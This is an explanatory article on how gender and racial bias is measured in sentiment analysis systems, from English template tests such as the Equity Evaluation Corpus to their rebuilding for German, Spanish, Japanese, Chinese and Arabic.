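# Gender and racial bias in sentiment analysis outside English

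## What is sentiment analysis, and when is it biased?

Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of text for how positive or negative it is, or for how strongly it expresses an emotion such as anger or joy. Research on it took off around 2000, with attempts to tell favourable customer reviews from unfavourable ones. According to *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023), such software now runs in hundreds of languages. Studies of English systems since 2018 have shown that a sentence's score can change when only the gender or race of the person it mentions is changed. There is much less evidence for other languages, partly because few people have built the test sentences these studies need.

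The simplest output is a label, such as positive, negative or, often, neutral. Systems built on product reviews tend to return a score from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), matching reviewers' star ratings. Other systems return a number between 0 and 1 for the intensity of a single emotion, so a furious message should score higher for anger than an irritated one. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, treats all of these as one field and notes that the feelings in a text may not be the writer's. If Drew writes that Jamie loved a television episode, the enthusiasm is Jamie's. Most research tries to identify the writer's feelings, often from the words alone.

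Companies use sentiment analysis to follow what customers think of their products, public-health researchers use it to study loneliness and depression, and governments use it to track opinion on their policies. Mohammad's *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) lists these uses and calls those by the military and intelligence services especially controversial. U.S. Customs and Border Protection, for example, has a social-media monitoring tool, Fivecast Onyx, that includes sentiment and emotion detection, according to 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media*. The agency told 404 Media that it does not use the tool for vetting or for processing travel applications.

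### Four ways to build a system

The oldest method is a word list, or lexicon, which pairs words with values. In Mohammad's 2020 examples, "delighted" is positive, "death" negative and "furniture" neutral. The software looks up the words of a text and combines their values. VADER, a popular lexicon tool, scores text from -1 to 1, and *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025) counts anything between -0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. A plain list handles context poorly, since "good" keeps its value in "was not good" unless someone writes a rule for negation. Word lists are still common in industry, according to *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation* (2026), because they are simple and an analyst can see why a text got its score.

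A classical classifier derives its word weights from examples. People label thousands of texts, and a statistical method such as logistic regression finds the weights that best reproduce their labels. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) did this with Turkish shopping reviews. They turned each review into at most 5,000 numbers, one per term. A term's number is larger the more often it occurs in that review and the rarer it is in the others.

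Developers pre-train a neural network on a huge body of unlabelled text, typically by having it fill in missing words. They then fine-tune it for a task by adding a small output layer with random starting values and training the whole network further on labelled examples. *A comprehensive survey of contemporary Arabic sentiment analysis* (2025) credits BERT, a 2018 Google model, with turning the field away from models trained for a single task.

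The newest method needs no labelled examples. A developer sends the text to a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, with an instruction such as "Classify this review as positive, neutral or negative."

Prompting has not made the older methods obsolete. In the Turkish test, a fine-tuned BERT model classified 83.7% of reviews correctly and logistic regression 79.6%, while Qwen3 32B, the best prompted model that answered every item, reached 77.3%. Neutral reviews accounted for most of the gap. Another prompted model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled 70.1% of them positive, and when Karakaş and Şimşek left them out, Qwen3 matched the fine-tuned model at about 90%. These prompted models were fairly small and open. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, on ten datasets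 in five languages, labelled for joy, sadness, anger and fear. The best prompted systems scored about one point out of 100 below models fine-tuned on the same dataset, though the test sets were too small to rule out a gap of four or five points.

How bias can enter a sentiment system depends on the method. A plain word list can score "my son feels devastated" and "my daughter feels devastated" differently only if "son" or "daughter" has its own value. A classifier can give "daughter" a negative weight because the word appeared in several negative training reviews. A pre-trained model also picks up associations from the unlabelled text it was first trained on.

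### The person in the text and the person who wrote it

Researchers use "racial bias" and "gender bias" for two different faults. A system may score a text differently because of who the text mentions, or it may score texts less accurately when people of a certain group wrote them. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, complained that loose terminology hides this difference. The two faults can also favor opposite groups. For example, a system might score sentences about women more positively than sentences about men, but score women's writing less accurately than men's.

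Studies of English text have found sentiment analysis less accurate on men's writing than on women's. Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, found this for classifiers tested on restaurant and hotel reviews. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where users tag each post with their own mood, so the labels came from the writers themselves. Word lists, trained classifiers and LLMs all made more errors on men's posts, and in no case was the error rate significantly higher for women.

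Such errors can distort research. Suppose equal shares of men and women are sad, and a classifier misses 20% of the women's sad posts but 30% of the men's. It then finds 80 sad posts by women for every 70 by men, so an analyst would report that sadness is 14% more common among women. Smirnov and colleagues calculated that such spurious differences could exceed 10% in about half of their combinations of model and mood, and reach 50% at worst. It is less clear whether the software is at fault. In a separate dataset, human readers guessing the emotion behind a short account of an event also did worse with men's accounts (27.8% wrong, against 23.6% for women's). Men may put less of the feeling into words.

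*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared tweets with many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to tweets with few or none. Among tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, wrongly reported it in 60% of the AAVE tweets and 25% of the others. GPT-4o mini made this mistake less often, but its rate was also more than twice as high for the AAVE tweets. The correct labels for the AAVE tweets came only from African American annotators fluent in the variety, which is the right way to determine what a tweet conveys. There were only three of these annotators and about 400 AAVE tweets, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the direction of the difference is probably right.

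An audit tests a finished system from outside, with controlled inputs. Most audits outside English look only at the people a text mentions. They grew out of *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018), which has the same focus and explicitly states that it does not compare accuracy across groups of writers. That choice is probably partly practical, because anyone can write sentences about men and women, but a test by writer needs real texts, reliable labels and knowledge of who wrote what.

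### What harm a biased score does

Blodgett and colleagues distinguish two types of harm. Representational harm arises when a system shows a social group in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. A Japanese system would do this kind of harm if it gave a sentence about an annoying conversation a lower score when "that person" was changed to "that Korean person", whether or not anyone acted on the score. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly. Kiritchenko and Mohammad give the example of customer-support software that puts a call from an angry man ahead of one from an equally angry woman.

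These scores can affect workers' pay. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers in British call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents work under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis, and union representatives said that the resulting metrics can change variable pay by up to 40%. Some suspected that the software penalises certain accents, but Pannini and Benassi did not test this.

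Researchers rarely measure allocational harm. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that Blodgett and colleagues reviewed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Studies of sentiment analysis usually measure only the scores, and what happens next depends on the product that uses them.

### Counterfactual pairs and the mean score gap

The standard test for bias against people mentioned in a text uses counterfactual pairs, which are two sentences identical except for one word or name that signals gender, race or another identity. For example, a sentence about an irritating conversation with a boy can be paired with the same sentence about a girl. Replacing "boy" with "woman" would change age as well as gender, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out in *Bias Beyond English*. Researchers generate many pairs at once from templates,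 which are sentences with blanks for a person and an emotion word. Most later tests derive from the Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEC), a set of 8,640 English template sentences by Kiritchenko and Mohammad.

The test assumes that both sentences deserve the same score. This is hard to dispute for the irritating conversation, whoever's irritation the software is meant to detect. The assumption is weaker when the swapped word has a tone of its own. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) notes that the Japanese word *gaijin* means roughly "foreigner" but sounds more negative. A lower score for a sentence containing it may therefore be a correct reading of the word.

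Given N pairs, let R be the score that the system returns. The mean score gap is

Mean score gap = (1/N) × Σ [ R(sentence with privileged group) − R(sentence with minoritised group) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs. The privileged group is the one with the higher social standing (men, or the ethnic majority) and the minoritised group is the other. On a scale from 1 to 5 the result lies between -4 and 4. Above zero, the system scores the minoritised group lower; below zero, it scores the privileged group lower, and a gender test can easily come out that way. The sign needs care when comparing studies, since Kiritchenko and Mohammad subtract the male score from the female one.

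An average hides a good deal. Take 100 pairs about men and women and three systems:

- System A gives 12 of the women's sentences a 2 where the men's get a 3, and scores the other 88 pairs equally. The gap is 12 × 1 / 100 = 0.12.
- System B gives three of the women's sentences a 1 where the men's get a 5, and scores the other 97 pairs equally. The gap is 3 × 4 / 100 = 0.12.
- System C does what B does to ten women's sentences, and does the reverse to ten men's. The gap is (10 × 4 − 10 × 4) / 100 = 0.

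By this measure, A and B are equally biased and C is perfectly fair, even though C gives opposite scores to the two sentences in one pair out of five. We can tell the three apart with a contingency table, which counts how often each combination of scores occurs within a pair. Here the rows are the scores for the man's sentence and the columns are the scores for the woman's.

System A:

| Man's \ woman's | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
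|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

System B:

| Man's \ woman's | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| **5** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

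System C:

| Man's \ woman's | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **2** | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| **5** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A system that ignored gender would have every pair on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The woman's sentence scored lower in pairs below the diagonal, and the man's scored lower in pairs above it. Pairs farther from the diagonal have larger score differences. The variance of these differences, which some studies report beside the mean, also differs across the three systems (about 0.11, 0.47 and 3.2), but it does not show which scores the two sentences in a pair received.

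The figure 0.12 is based on Kiritchenko and Mohammad's finding that average differences in English systems were at most about 3% of the score range, which here is four points. Both 2023 studies shade this band in their charts as a visual guide. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call the choice arbitrary and warn that a gap inside the band may still be unacceptable for some uses. With System B, for example, three people in a hundred would have their score change from the best possible to the worst.

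### What counts as race

Gender tests are similar across studies, using pairs such as "he" and "she" or "brother" and "sister", but race tests vary. The English test compares first names common among African Americans with first names common among European Americans. The Japanese test covers ethnic and national minorities, such as Koreans, the German test covers immigrant groups, such as Turks, and the Spanish test uses first names that people associate with migrants. A study of "racial bias" may therefore be measuring reactions to skin colour, ethnicity, nationality or migrant origin.

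*A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) follows social scientists in treating race as a product of history and power, with no true set of categories to find. Even one person's race has several dimensions, such as the race they identify with and the race others take them to be. The US census classifies "Hispanic" as an ethnicity, but two thirds of the people who identify as Hispanic consider it part of their race. First names signal only perceived race, and their associations seldom carry over to another country. A gap of 0.12 for African American names in an English system and a gap of 0.12 for Turkish immigrants in a German system therefore measure different things, and they cannot establish that the two systems are equally racist.

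## What have studies of English found about gender and race?

The best-known bias test of English sentiment analysis was part of SemEval-2018 Task 1, a contest in which research teams built software to score tweets for emotion. Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who were among the organisers, had every team run its finished system on a second set of sentences. The teams learned what that set was for only after the contest, so they could not tune their systems to look fair. The test covered 219 submissions from 50 teams, while earlier studies had examined one or two systems at a time.

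Many submissions combined a classical classifier or an early neural network with existing word lists and other resources. Google published BERT later that year, so the figures describe an older generation of software. The contest also had Arabic and Spanish tracks, but the bias analysis covered only English.

### How the Equity Evaluation Corpus works

The second set of sentences was the Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEC), for which Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote 11 templates. Seven have blanks for a person and an emotion word, and produce sentences such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking". The other four have a blank only for the person and express no emotion, as in "I saw Jerome in the market".

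There are 60 ways to fill the person blank. Forty are first names: ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men. The other 20 are noun phrases and pronouns in ten matched pairs, such as "my sister" and "my brother". Each of the seven emotional templates takes 20 emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. (Templates about a person's state use words like "irritated", and templates about a situation use words like "outrageous", so the corpus has 40 emotion words in all.) The total is

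(7 × 20 + 4) × 60 = 144 × 60 = 8,640 sentences.

The sentences have no correct scores, so their scores are only useful in comparison with each other. For gender, Kiritchenko and Mohammad made 11 comparisons for each of the 144 combinations of template and emotion word, which gives 1,584 pairs of scores. Ten of the 11 compared a female phrase with its male counterpart, and the other compared the average score for all the female first names with the average for all the male ones. For race, they made one comparison per combination, between the average for the 20 African American names and the average for the 20 European American names, which gives 144 pairs.

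They then ran a paired t-test on each submission, once for gender and once for race. For n pairs, the test statistic is

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n).

A large t means that the average difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. With 438 tests, the usual 5% threshold would produce about 22 false alarms even if every system were unbiased. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore counted a gap as significant only if its p-value fell below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

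The test treats the 1,584 differences as separate pieces of evidence, although they all come from the same ten phrase pairs and 40 names. No threshold can fix this. If a system gives "mom" a slightly higher value than "dad", that one difference affects 144 comparisons. A significant result is therefore strong evidence that the system treats these particular words differently, but weaker evidence about how it treats women and men in general.

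### Gender

Each submission predicted either the intensity of one of the four emotions or the valence of the text (how positive it is), on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Score | Submissions | No significant gap | Higher for female phrases | Higher for male phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 12 | 21 | 13 |
| Fear | 46 | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Joy | 45 | 12 | 25 | 8 |
| Sadness | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 |
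| Valence | 36 | 5 | 22 | 9 |

Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of systems consistently scored one gender higher. On valence, 22 of 36 systems rated sentences about women as more positive, and nine rated sentences about men as more positive. More systems also gave sentences about women higher scores for anger and joy, while more gave sentences about men higher scores for fear. Systems were almost evenly split on sadness. Kiritchenko and Mohammad noted that these results fit two stereotypes, that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening.

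The differences were mostly small. In submissions with a significant gap, the average was at most 3% (0.03 on this scale). That overstates the mean score gap, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged the pairs that favoured women separately from the pairs that favoured men. Among the 22 submissions that rated women's sentences more positively, women led by an average of 0.023 in the pairs that favoured women, and men led by 0.013 in the pairs that favoured men, so the gap over all pairs must be below 0.023. Single pairs differed by up to 0.34, except in one very inaccurate submission, which the paper's charts leave out, where differences covered the whole range from -1 to 1.

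Submissions without a significant gender gap could still be unfair. On anger, the 12 such submissions had the largest differences of any group, averaging 0.042 where the woman's sentence scored higher and 0.043 where the man's did. The 21 that consistently favoured female phrases averaged 0.019 and 0.014. Like System C in the earlier example, the 12 had differences in both directions that nearly cancelled out. Most of them also did badly at the contest's task of scoring tweets. Among the accurate systems, a consistent gap was, if anything, more common. Of the top five, three had no significant gender gap on anger, but only one had none on joy and only one on sadness.

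When Kiritchenko and Mohammad looked at the neutral templates alone, only five of the 36 valence submissions had a significant gap, all in favour of women. This is partly because these templates yield just 44 pairs, too few to detect a small gap reliably. The average differences were slightly larger than in the full corpus, plausibly because a phrase like "my aunt" has more influence on the score when the sentence has no emotional word like "heartbreaking" to outweigh it.

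### Race

| Score | Submissions | No significant gap | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

The race results are much more uniform. Most submissions scored sentences with African American names higher for anger, fear and sadness, and sentences with European American names higher for joy and valence. Of the 36 valence submissions, 29 rated sentences with European American names as more positive, and only three had no significant gap. Across all five tasks, 33 of the 219 submissions had no significant race gap, compared with 52 for gender.

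But the race gaps were smaller than the gender gaps. The 29 valence submissions that favoured European American names did so by an average of 0.011, about half the figure for gender. The spread between a system's largest and smallest differences was at most 0.15 for race and 0.57 for gender.

The design of the test probably explains much of this. Each gender comparison on a noun phrase compares one word with another, so any oddity in how a system scores "mom" directly affects the result. The race comparisons use averages over two sets of 20 names, so an oddity in one name counts for only a twentieth of its set's average. The race differences therefore vary less, which makes a small gap easier to distinguish from noise.

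A hypothetical system could have a mean gap of 0.005 on both tests, with a standard deviation of the differences of 0.08 for gender and 0.01 for race. Then t = 0.005 / (0.08 / √1,584) ≈ 2.5 for gender and t = 0.005 / (0.01 / √144) = 6 for race. The corrected threshold requires a t of about 4, so this system would count as biased by race but not by gender, although the two gaps are the same size. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's conclusion that bias was "more widely prevalent for race" is true of their count of significant results, but that count might have been lower if they had compared names one pair at a time, Latoya with Heather and Jamel with Josh.

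The agreement on direction is harder to dismiss. Of the 33 valence submissions with a significant race gap, 29 had gaps in the same direction. Of the 31 with a significant gender gap, 22 agreed on the direction of that gap.

### Where the bias came from

One of the 219 submissions was the organisers' own baseline, a simple classifier trained only on which words appeared in the contest's labelled tweets, so any gap in its scores had to come from those tweets. It scored male phrases higher for anger, fear and sadness, and female phrases higher for valence, with spreads of 0.09 to 0.2. The organisers had collected the tweets in a standard way, by searching Twitter for emotion words and having people label the results, so ordinary training data can evidently carry gender bias by itself.

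The baseline had almost no racial gap. Its spread was below 0.002, and its tiny differences on valence, anger, fear and sadness went in the opposite direction from those of most submissions. Probably few of the training tweets contained names like Lakisha or Terrence, so the classifier would have had little to learn from. If so, most of the racial bias in the other submissions came from elsewhere, most likely from the resources that teams borrowed. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not identify the source, but they warned that a learning method and its resources can amplify, reverse or mask what is in the training data.

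The most common borrowed resource was the word embedding, a list of numbers for each word that a program computes from huge amounts of unlabelled text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, so a classifier can make a guess about words that never appeared in its labelled examples, including first names. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) describes how a model may attach negativity to a person's name if the name often occurs in negative contexts. In its tests, swapping names in four genres of English text changed the scores for sentiment and for toxicity (how abusive a text is).

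The programmer Robyn Speer had already demonstrated the problem in a 2017 ConceptNet tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. Speer takes popular word embeddings and a list of positive and negative words, trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of word apart, and uses it to score sentences. Every step is standard practice, and the resulting sentiment classifier is racially biased. Speer then measures the bias and reduces it with better data, which also makes the classifier more accurate.

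In 2019 Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, turned a similar recipe into a measurement. They trained a classifier on a trusted list of positive and negative words, so that any bias had to come from the embedding. They then had it estimate the probability that each of a set of neutral words, such as "Mexican" or "Scottish", was negative. Suppose there are m such words. Dividing each word's probability by the sum of all m gives its share of the total negativity, p. The bias score is

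Score = Σ p × ln(m × p)

where the sum runs over the m words. If every word has the same share, the score is zero. With four words, one holding half of the negativity and the others a sixth each, it is 0.5 × ln 2 + 3 × (1/6) × ln(4/6) ≈ 0.14.

| Embedding | Nationality words | Religion words |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Word2vec | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| ConceptNet | 0.01 | 0.03 |

GloVe and Word2vec were among the most popular embeddings of the time, while ConceptNet, Speer's project, mixes such embeddings with curated sources. The choice of embedding greatly affected how unevenly a classifier would treat nationalities. However, the score depends only on each word's share of the total negative probability, so it does not reflect how large the probabilities are. Four words with negative probabilities of 3%, 1%, 1% and 1% get the same 0.14 as four words with 90%, 30%, 30% and 30%, although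 a system would be likely to call a word negative only in the second case.

Sweeney and Najafian (2020) then proposed a remedy in *Reducing sentiment polarity for demographic attributes in word embeddings using adversarial learning*. In *Identifying and Mitigating Unintended Demographic Bias in Machine Learning for NLP*, an MIT lecture on their work, Nakeshimana explains that words like "American", "Mexican" and "German" should sit at a neutral point between positive and negative words, without losing the rest of their meaning. Adversarial learning usually trains one model to detect an unwanted signal and another to adjust the data to hide it. The corrected embeddings improved a toxicity classifier's results on template sentences. Nakeshimana adds that there is "no silver bullet", since bias can enter at any stage, from collecting text to setting the threshold for a decision.

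### Fine-tuned models

Developers have largely replaced these embeddings with pre-trained networks. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) includes a new run of the EEC on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews. The model scored sentences about women as less negative than sentences about men, by about 0.04, and sentences with European American names higher than those with African American names, by about 0.03. Both gaps are small, at 0.18 and 0.14 of a standard deviation, and the evidence for the race gap is only moderately strong (p < 0.05). But both run in the same direction as in most of the 2018 valence submissions, despite the change in technology.

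*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* also points out that the EEC cannot reveal stereotypes outside its own small vocabulary. A system could treat "Ebony feels angry" and "Amanda feels angry" alike and still show bias on a sentence about a job interview or an arrest. *BTC-SAM* (2025) tries to cover a wider range by having a language model write the test sentences. The tester names a social group and a concept, and the model writes short sentences that link them, such as one about a leader whose followers admire his decisions. The model is then told to swap the identity, so that "his" becomes "her". The resulting sentences are far more varied than the EEC's 11 templates allow, but it is harder to be sure that both versions deserve the same score, because nobody has checked each sentence as Kiritchenko and Mohammad did with theirs.

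### Bias against writers

The EEC cannot detect a system that misreads texts written by a particular group. Thelwall took the hotel and restaurant reviews mentioned earlier from TripAdvisor users living in the UK, and inferred each reviewer's gender from their first name. The classifier had to predict the reviewer's own rating from the text, and each rating was equally common in the men's and women's reviews. With 4,000 reviews of three-star hotels as training data, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was about 0.78 for women's reviews and between 0.745 and 0.76 for men's. The correlation was nearly always higher for women's reviews with other types of business and other amounts of data too.

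Training on men's reviews alone did not close the gap in accuracy between men's and women's reviews. It often slightly improved accuracy on men's reviews, but doubling the training data with reviews by both genders improved it more. Thelwall recommended measuring accuracy separately for each gender and correcting the totals.

The TalkLife study by Smirnov and colleagues used much newer tools. Besides language models, they tested six fine-tuned classifiers and three word-list tools, including LIWC, a commercial program popular with psychologists. They distinguished two kinds of error on emotional posts: labeling a post with the opposite sentiment and labeling it neutral. The first error was significantly more common for men in all 18 combinations of tool and sentiment, and in 115 of 144 combinations of tool and mood. The gap between men and women was even larger for the second error, so the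 software's main fault is labeling men's emotional posts neutral.

The resulting spurious differences vary widely by mood. When women and men are equally excited, the tools on average report 24% more excitement among the women. The figure is 17% for "furious" and 16% for "lonely", but only 5% for "angry" and 4% for "annoyed". All the posts date from January 2019 or earlier, and the percentages may not apply to other kinds of text, such as product reviews.

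The main evidence on how systems treat writers of different races is the test of African American Vernacular English described earlier. Like the 2018 contest, in which 28 of 46 systems gave African American names higher anger scores, it suggests bias against African Americans. Scoring a name as angrier and misreading a dialect are different faults and may have different causes, but one system could easily have both.

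Non-native speakers are another group whose English differs from the training data. People writing in a second language prefer words that resemble words in their first, so a French speaker is more likely to write "fatigue" and a German speaker "weary". In *Mitigation of Unintended Biases against Non-Native English Texts in Sentiment Analysis*, Zhiltsova, Caton and Mulwa paired 292 English nouns of French origin, 32 of Spanish origin and 45 of Italian origin with synonyms of different origin. They put both words of each pair into a template adapted from the EEC, similar to "Talking about the deficit made me feel sad", with all 40 emotion words, and scored the sentences with the word-list tools VADER, Afinn, TextBlob and SentimentR.

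The French-derived words got significantly different scores from their synonyms in 15 of 16 combinations of tool and emotion, and the Spanish-derived words in eight of 16. There was no difference for Italian because none of the Italian-derived words or their synonyms appeared in any of the word lists. SentimentR, the tool with the longest list, was the most affected, with different scores for 133 of the 292 French pairs. When the researchers gave each borrowed word the same value as its synonym, the difference disappeared for Spanish, and for French in all the sentences about anger, fear and sadness. For French, it remained in some joyful sentences, partly because SentimentR splits up a synonym like "dress shop" and scores the words separately.

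Zhiltsova and colleagues mainly studied word lists and did not score whole texts by French or Spanish speakers. Native speakers also write "deficit", and some pairs may really differ in tone, since synonyms are rarely exact. Still, the test shows that these tools' scores can depend on which of two near-equivalent words a writer prefers, and a person's first language influences that preference.

### Why gender bias can run against men

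The gender results may be surprising, since women are the minoritised group in this research. Most of the systems that showed bias gave sentences about men lower valence scores, and in every accuracy test above, systems made more errors on men's writing. These two patterns have different explanations.

The accuracy gap seems to come mainly from how men write. Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in sentiment analysis*, also found it with a word-list tool, and concluded that men's sentiment is harder to detect because it is less explicit. A person who writes "I'm so lonely tonight" is easier to classify than one who writes "another Friday with the dog". Smirnov and colleagues cite psychological research in which men report more difficulty describing their feelings. Another possible cause is that the people who label training data misread men, and the software copies their mistakes. The human readers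 mentioned earlier did make more errors with men's texts, and even a majority vote among five of them was wrong for 23.4% of men's texts and 18.2% of women's. But labelling errors cannot fully explain the gap, because Thelwall used the reviewers' own ratings as labels and the classifier still did worse on men.

The lower scores for sentences about men are harder to explain. The 2018 baseline indicates that tweets mentioning men were more often angry, frightened or sad in the training data, and a classifier that counts words would reproduce this. Thelwall cites a study of 75,000 Facebook users in which women used more words for positive emotion and men expressed more anger. That might explain the lower scores if people mostly wrote about their own gender, but the link is weak because phrases like "my husband" and "my boyfriend" probably occur mostly in posts by women.

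The direction of the bias also depends on what a system predicts and what else it has learned from. On anger, the baseline gave men higher scores, while 21 of the 34 submissions with a significant gap gave women higher scores. Borrowed resources may have reversed the bias in the tweets. A less negative score can also be the more harmful one. If a counselling service used sentiment scores to answer the most negative messages first, a system that rated "my daughter feels miserable" as less negative than "my son feels miserable" would leave the daughter waiting longer.

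## How is an English bias test rebuilt for another language?

The Equity Evaluation Corpus is easy to generate because English words rarely change form, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad could put almost any person and any emotion word into a template and get a grammatical sentence. In many other languages, changing the person changes other words in the sentence too. An audit also needs groups and names that mean something to speakers of the language. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues rebuilt the corpus for German, Spanish, Japanese and simplified Chinese in *Bias Beyond English*, and Câmara, Taneja and colleagues did so for Spanish and Arabic in *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (2022).

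### One template, several grammars

One of the EEC's templates is "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]". With pronouns and the word "irritating", it becomes:

| Language | Counterfactual pair |
|---|---|
| English | The conversation with him / her was irritating. |
| German | Das Gespräch mit ihm / ihr war irritierend. |
| Spanish | La conversación con él / ella fue irritante. |
| Japanese | Kare / kanojo to no kaiwa wa iraira sareta. |
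| Chinese | 跟他 / 她的谈话很令人生气。 |

German words change with their role in the sentence. "He" is *er* in "He feels angry" but *ihm* after *mit* ("with"), where "she" becomes *ihr*. Articles and some nouns change as well, so *der Türke* ("the Turk") becomes *dem Türken*. Each person therefore needs several entries in the word list, and each template needs a label for the entry to use, such as "person dative object" after *mit*. Emotion words can change too. *Irritierend* has no ending after *war* ("was"), but "in an irritating situation" is *in einer irritierenden Situation*.

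In the Spanish template, the emotion word agrees with *conversación*, which is feminine no matter who took part. *Irritante* has the same form for both genders, but *fastidioso* ("annoying") becomes *fastidiosa* even when the conversation was with a man. In templates about a person's feelings, the emotion word agrees with the person instead. "He feels irritated" is *Él se siente irritado* and "She feels irritated" is *Ella se siente irritada*, so both the pronoun and the emotion word change.

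In Spanish, the gender ending on an adjective can affect the score. A classifier that only counts words, like the baseline in *Bias Beyond English*, treats *irritado* and *irritada* as unrelated words and can learn a different value for each. In reviews, the ending often matches the gender of the reviewer or of the noun for the product. Adjective endings alone could therefore give a Spanish system a gender gap, which they cannot do in English, so a larger gap in Spanish would not show that Spanish reviewers are more prejudiced.

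Spanish also expresses some emotions with "to be" and others with "to have". Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give the example of anger, which allows both: *estoy enfadado* ("I am angry") and *tengo un enfado* (literally "I have an anger"). Many emotions allow only one in idiomatic Spanish, so a single template cannot take every emotion word. The choice of verb determines how many times the sentence shows gender. *Ella está asustada* ("she is scared") shows it twice, while *Ella tiene miedo* ("she has fear") shows it once.

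In Spanish, unlike in English, the adjective in the template "[Person] made me feel [emotion word]" agrees with "me", so the translator has to decide whether the speaker is a man or a woman and keep that choice in both sentences of a pair. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023), a dataset for uncovering demographic bias, includes both masculine and feminine translations where the English is ambiguous. Machine translations from English scored almost eight points higher on average against the masculine version than against the feminine one on spBLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Most speakers in a machine-translated EEC would therefore probably be men.

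For Japanese, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues added a distinction between active and passive forms. The conversation template takes the passive of an emotion verb, followed by the past ending *-ta*. The paper's examples, *iraira sata* and *mukatsukata*, both seem to lack the syllable *re* that the passive needs (*sareta*, *mukatsukareta*). If the test sentences contain the same error, the systems scored malformed words. Both sentences in a pair would contain it, so it would not directly favour either group, but it would make the scores less reliable. The pronouns are also imperfect equivalents of "he" and "she", since *kanojo* is also the ordinary word for "girlfriend".

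Chinese needed the least work because its adjectives and verbs do not change form. The characters for "he" (他) and "she" (她) are pronounced the same and differ only in their left-hand part. Chinese does not use reflexive pronouns as English does, however, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced "found himself/herself in a [emotion word] situation" with more natural wording, closer to "was in a [emotion word] situation".

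### Two sets of sentences for Arabic

Câmara and colleagues split their whole Arabic corpus by gender, with one set of templates and emotion words for sentences about men and another for sentences about women. Arabic verbs agree with their subject in gender, so "goes" is *tadhhab* for a girl and *yadhhab* for a boy. "With him" and "with her" are also single words, *ma'ahu* and *ma'aha*.

The conversation template may have produced ungrammatical Arabic sentences. The Arabic word for conversation, *muhadatha*, is feminine, so the emotion word should be feminine whether the conversation is with a man or a woman, as in Spanish. But the Câmara corpus has separate masculine and feminine lists for all emotion words, including those that describe situations. If the program used the masculine list for sentences about men, "The conversation with him was irritating" would contain a grammatical error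 and "The conversation with her was irritating" would not. A system might score the two differently because of that error alone.

Native speakers reviewed the generated sentences and may have caught this. They worked from instructions that asked whether each sentence was grammatical and had the same meaning as the English. However, the lists in the paper's appendix contain several other mistakes:

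- The captions of the masculine and feminine Arabic word lists appear to be the wrong way round.
- Eight of the ten Spanish pairs of noun phrases are in the wrong columns, with *mi hermano* ("my brother") under "female" and *mi hermana* ("my sister") under "male".
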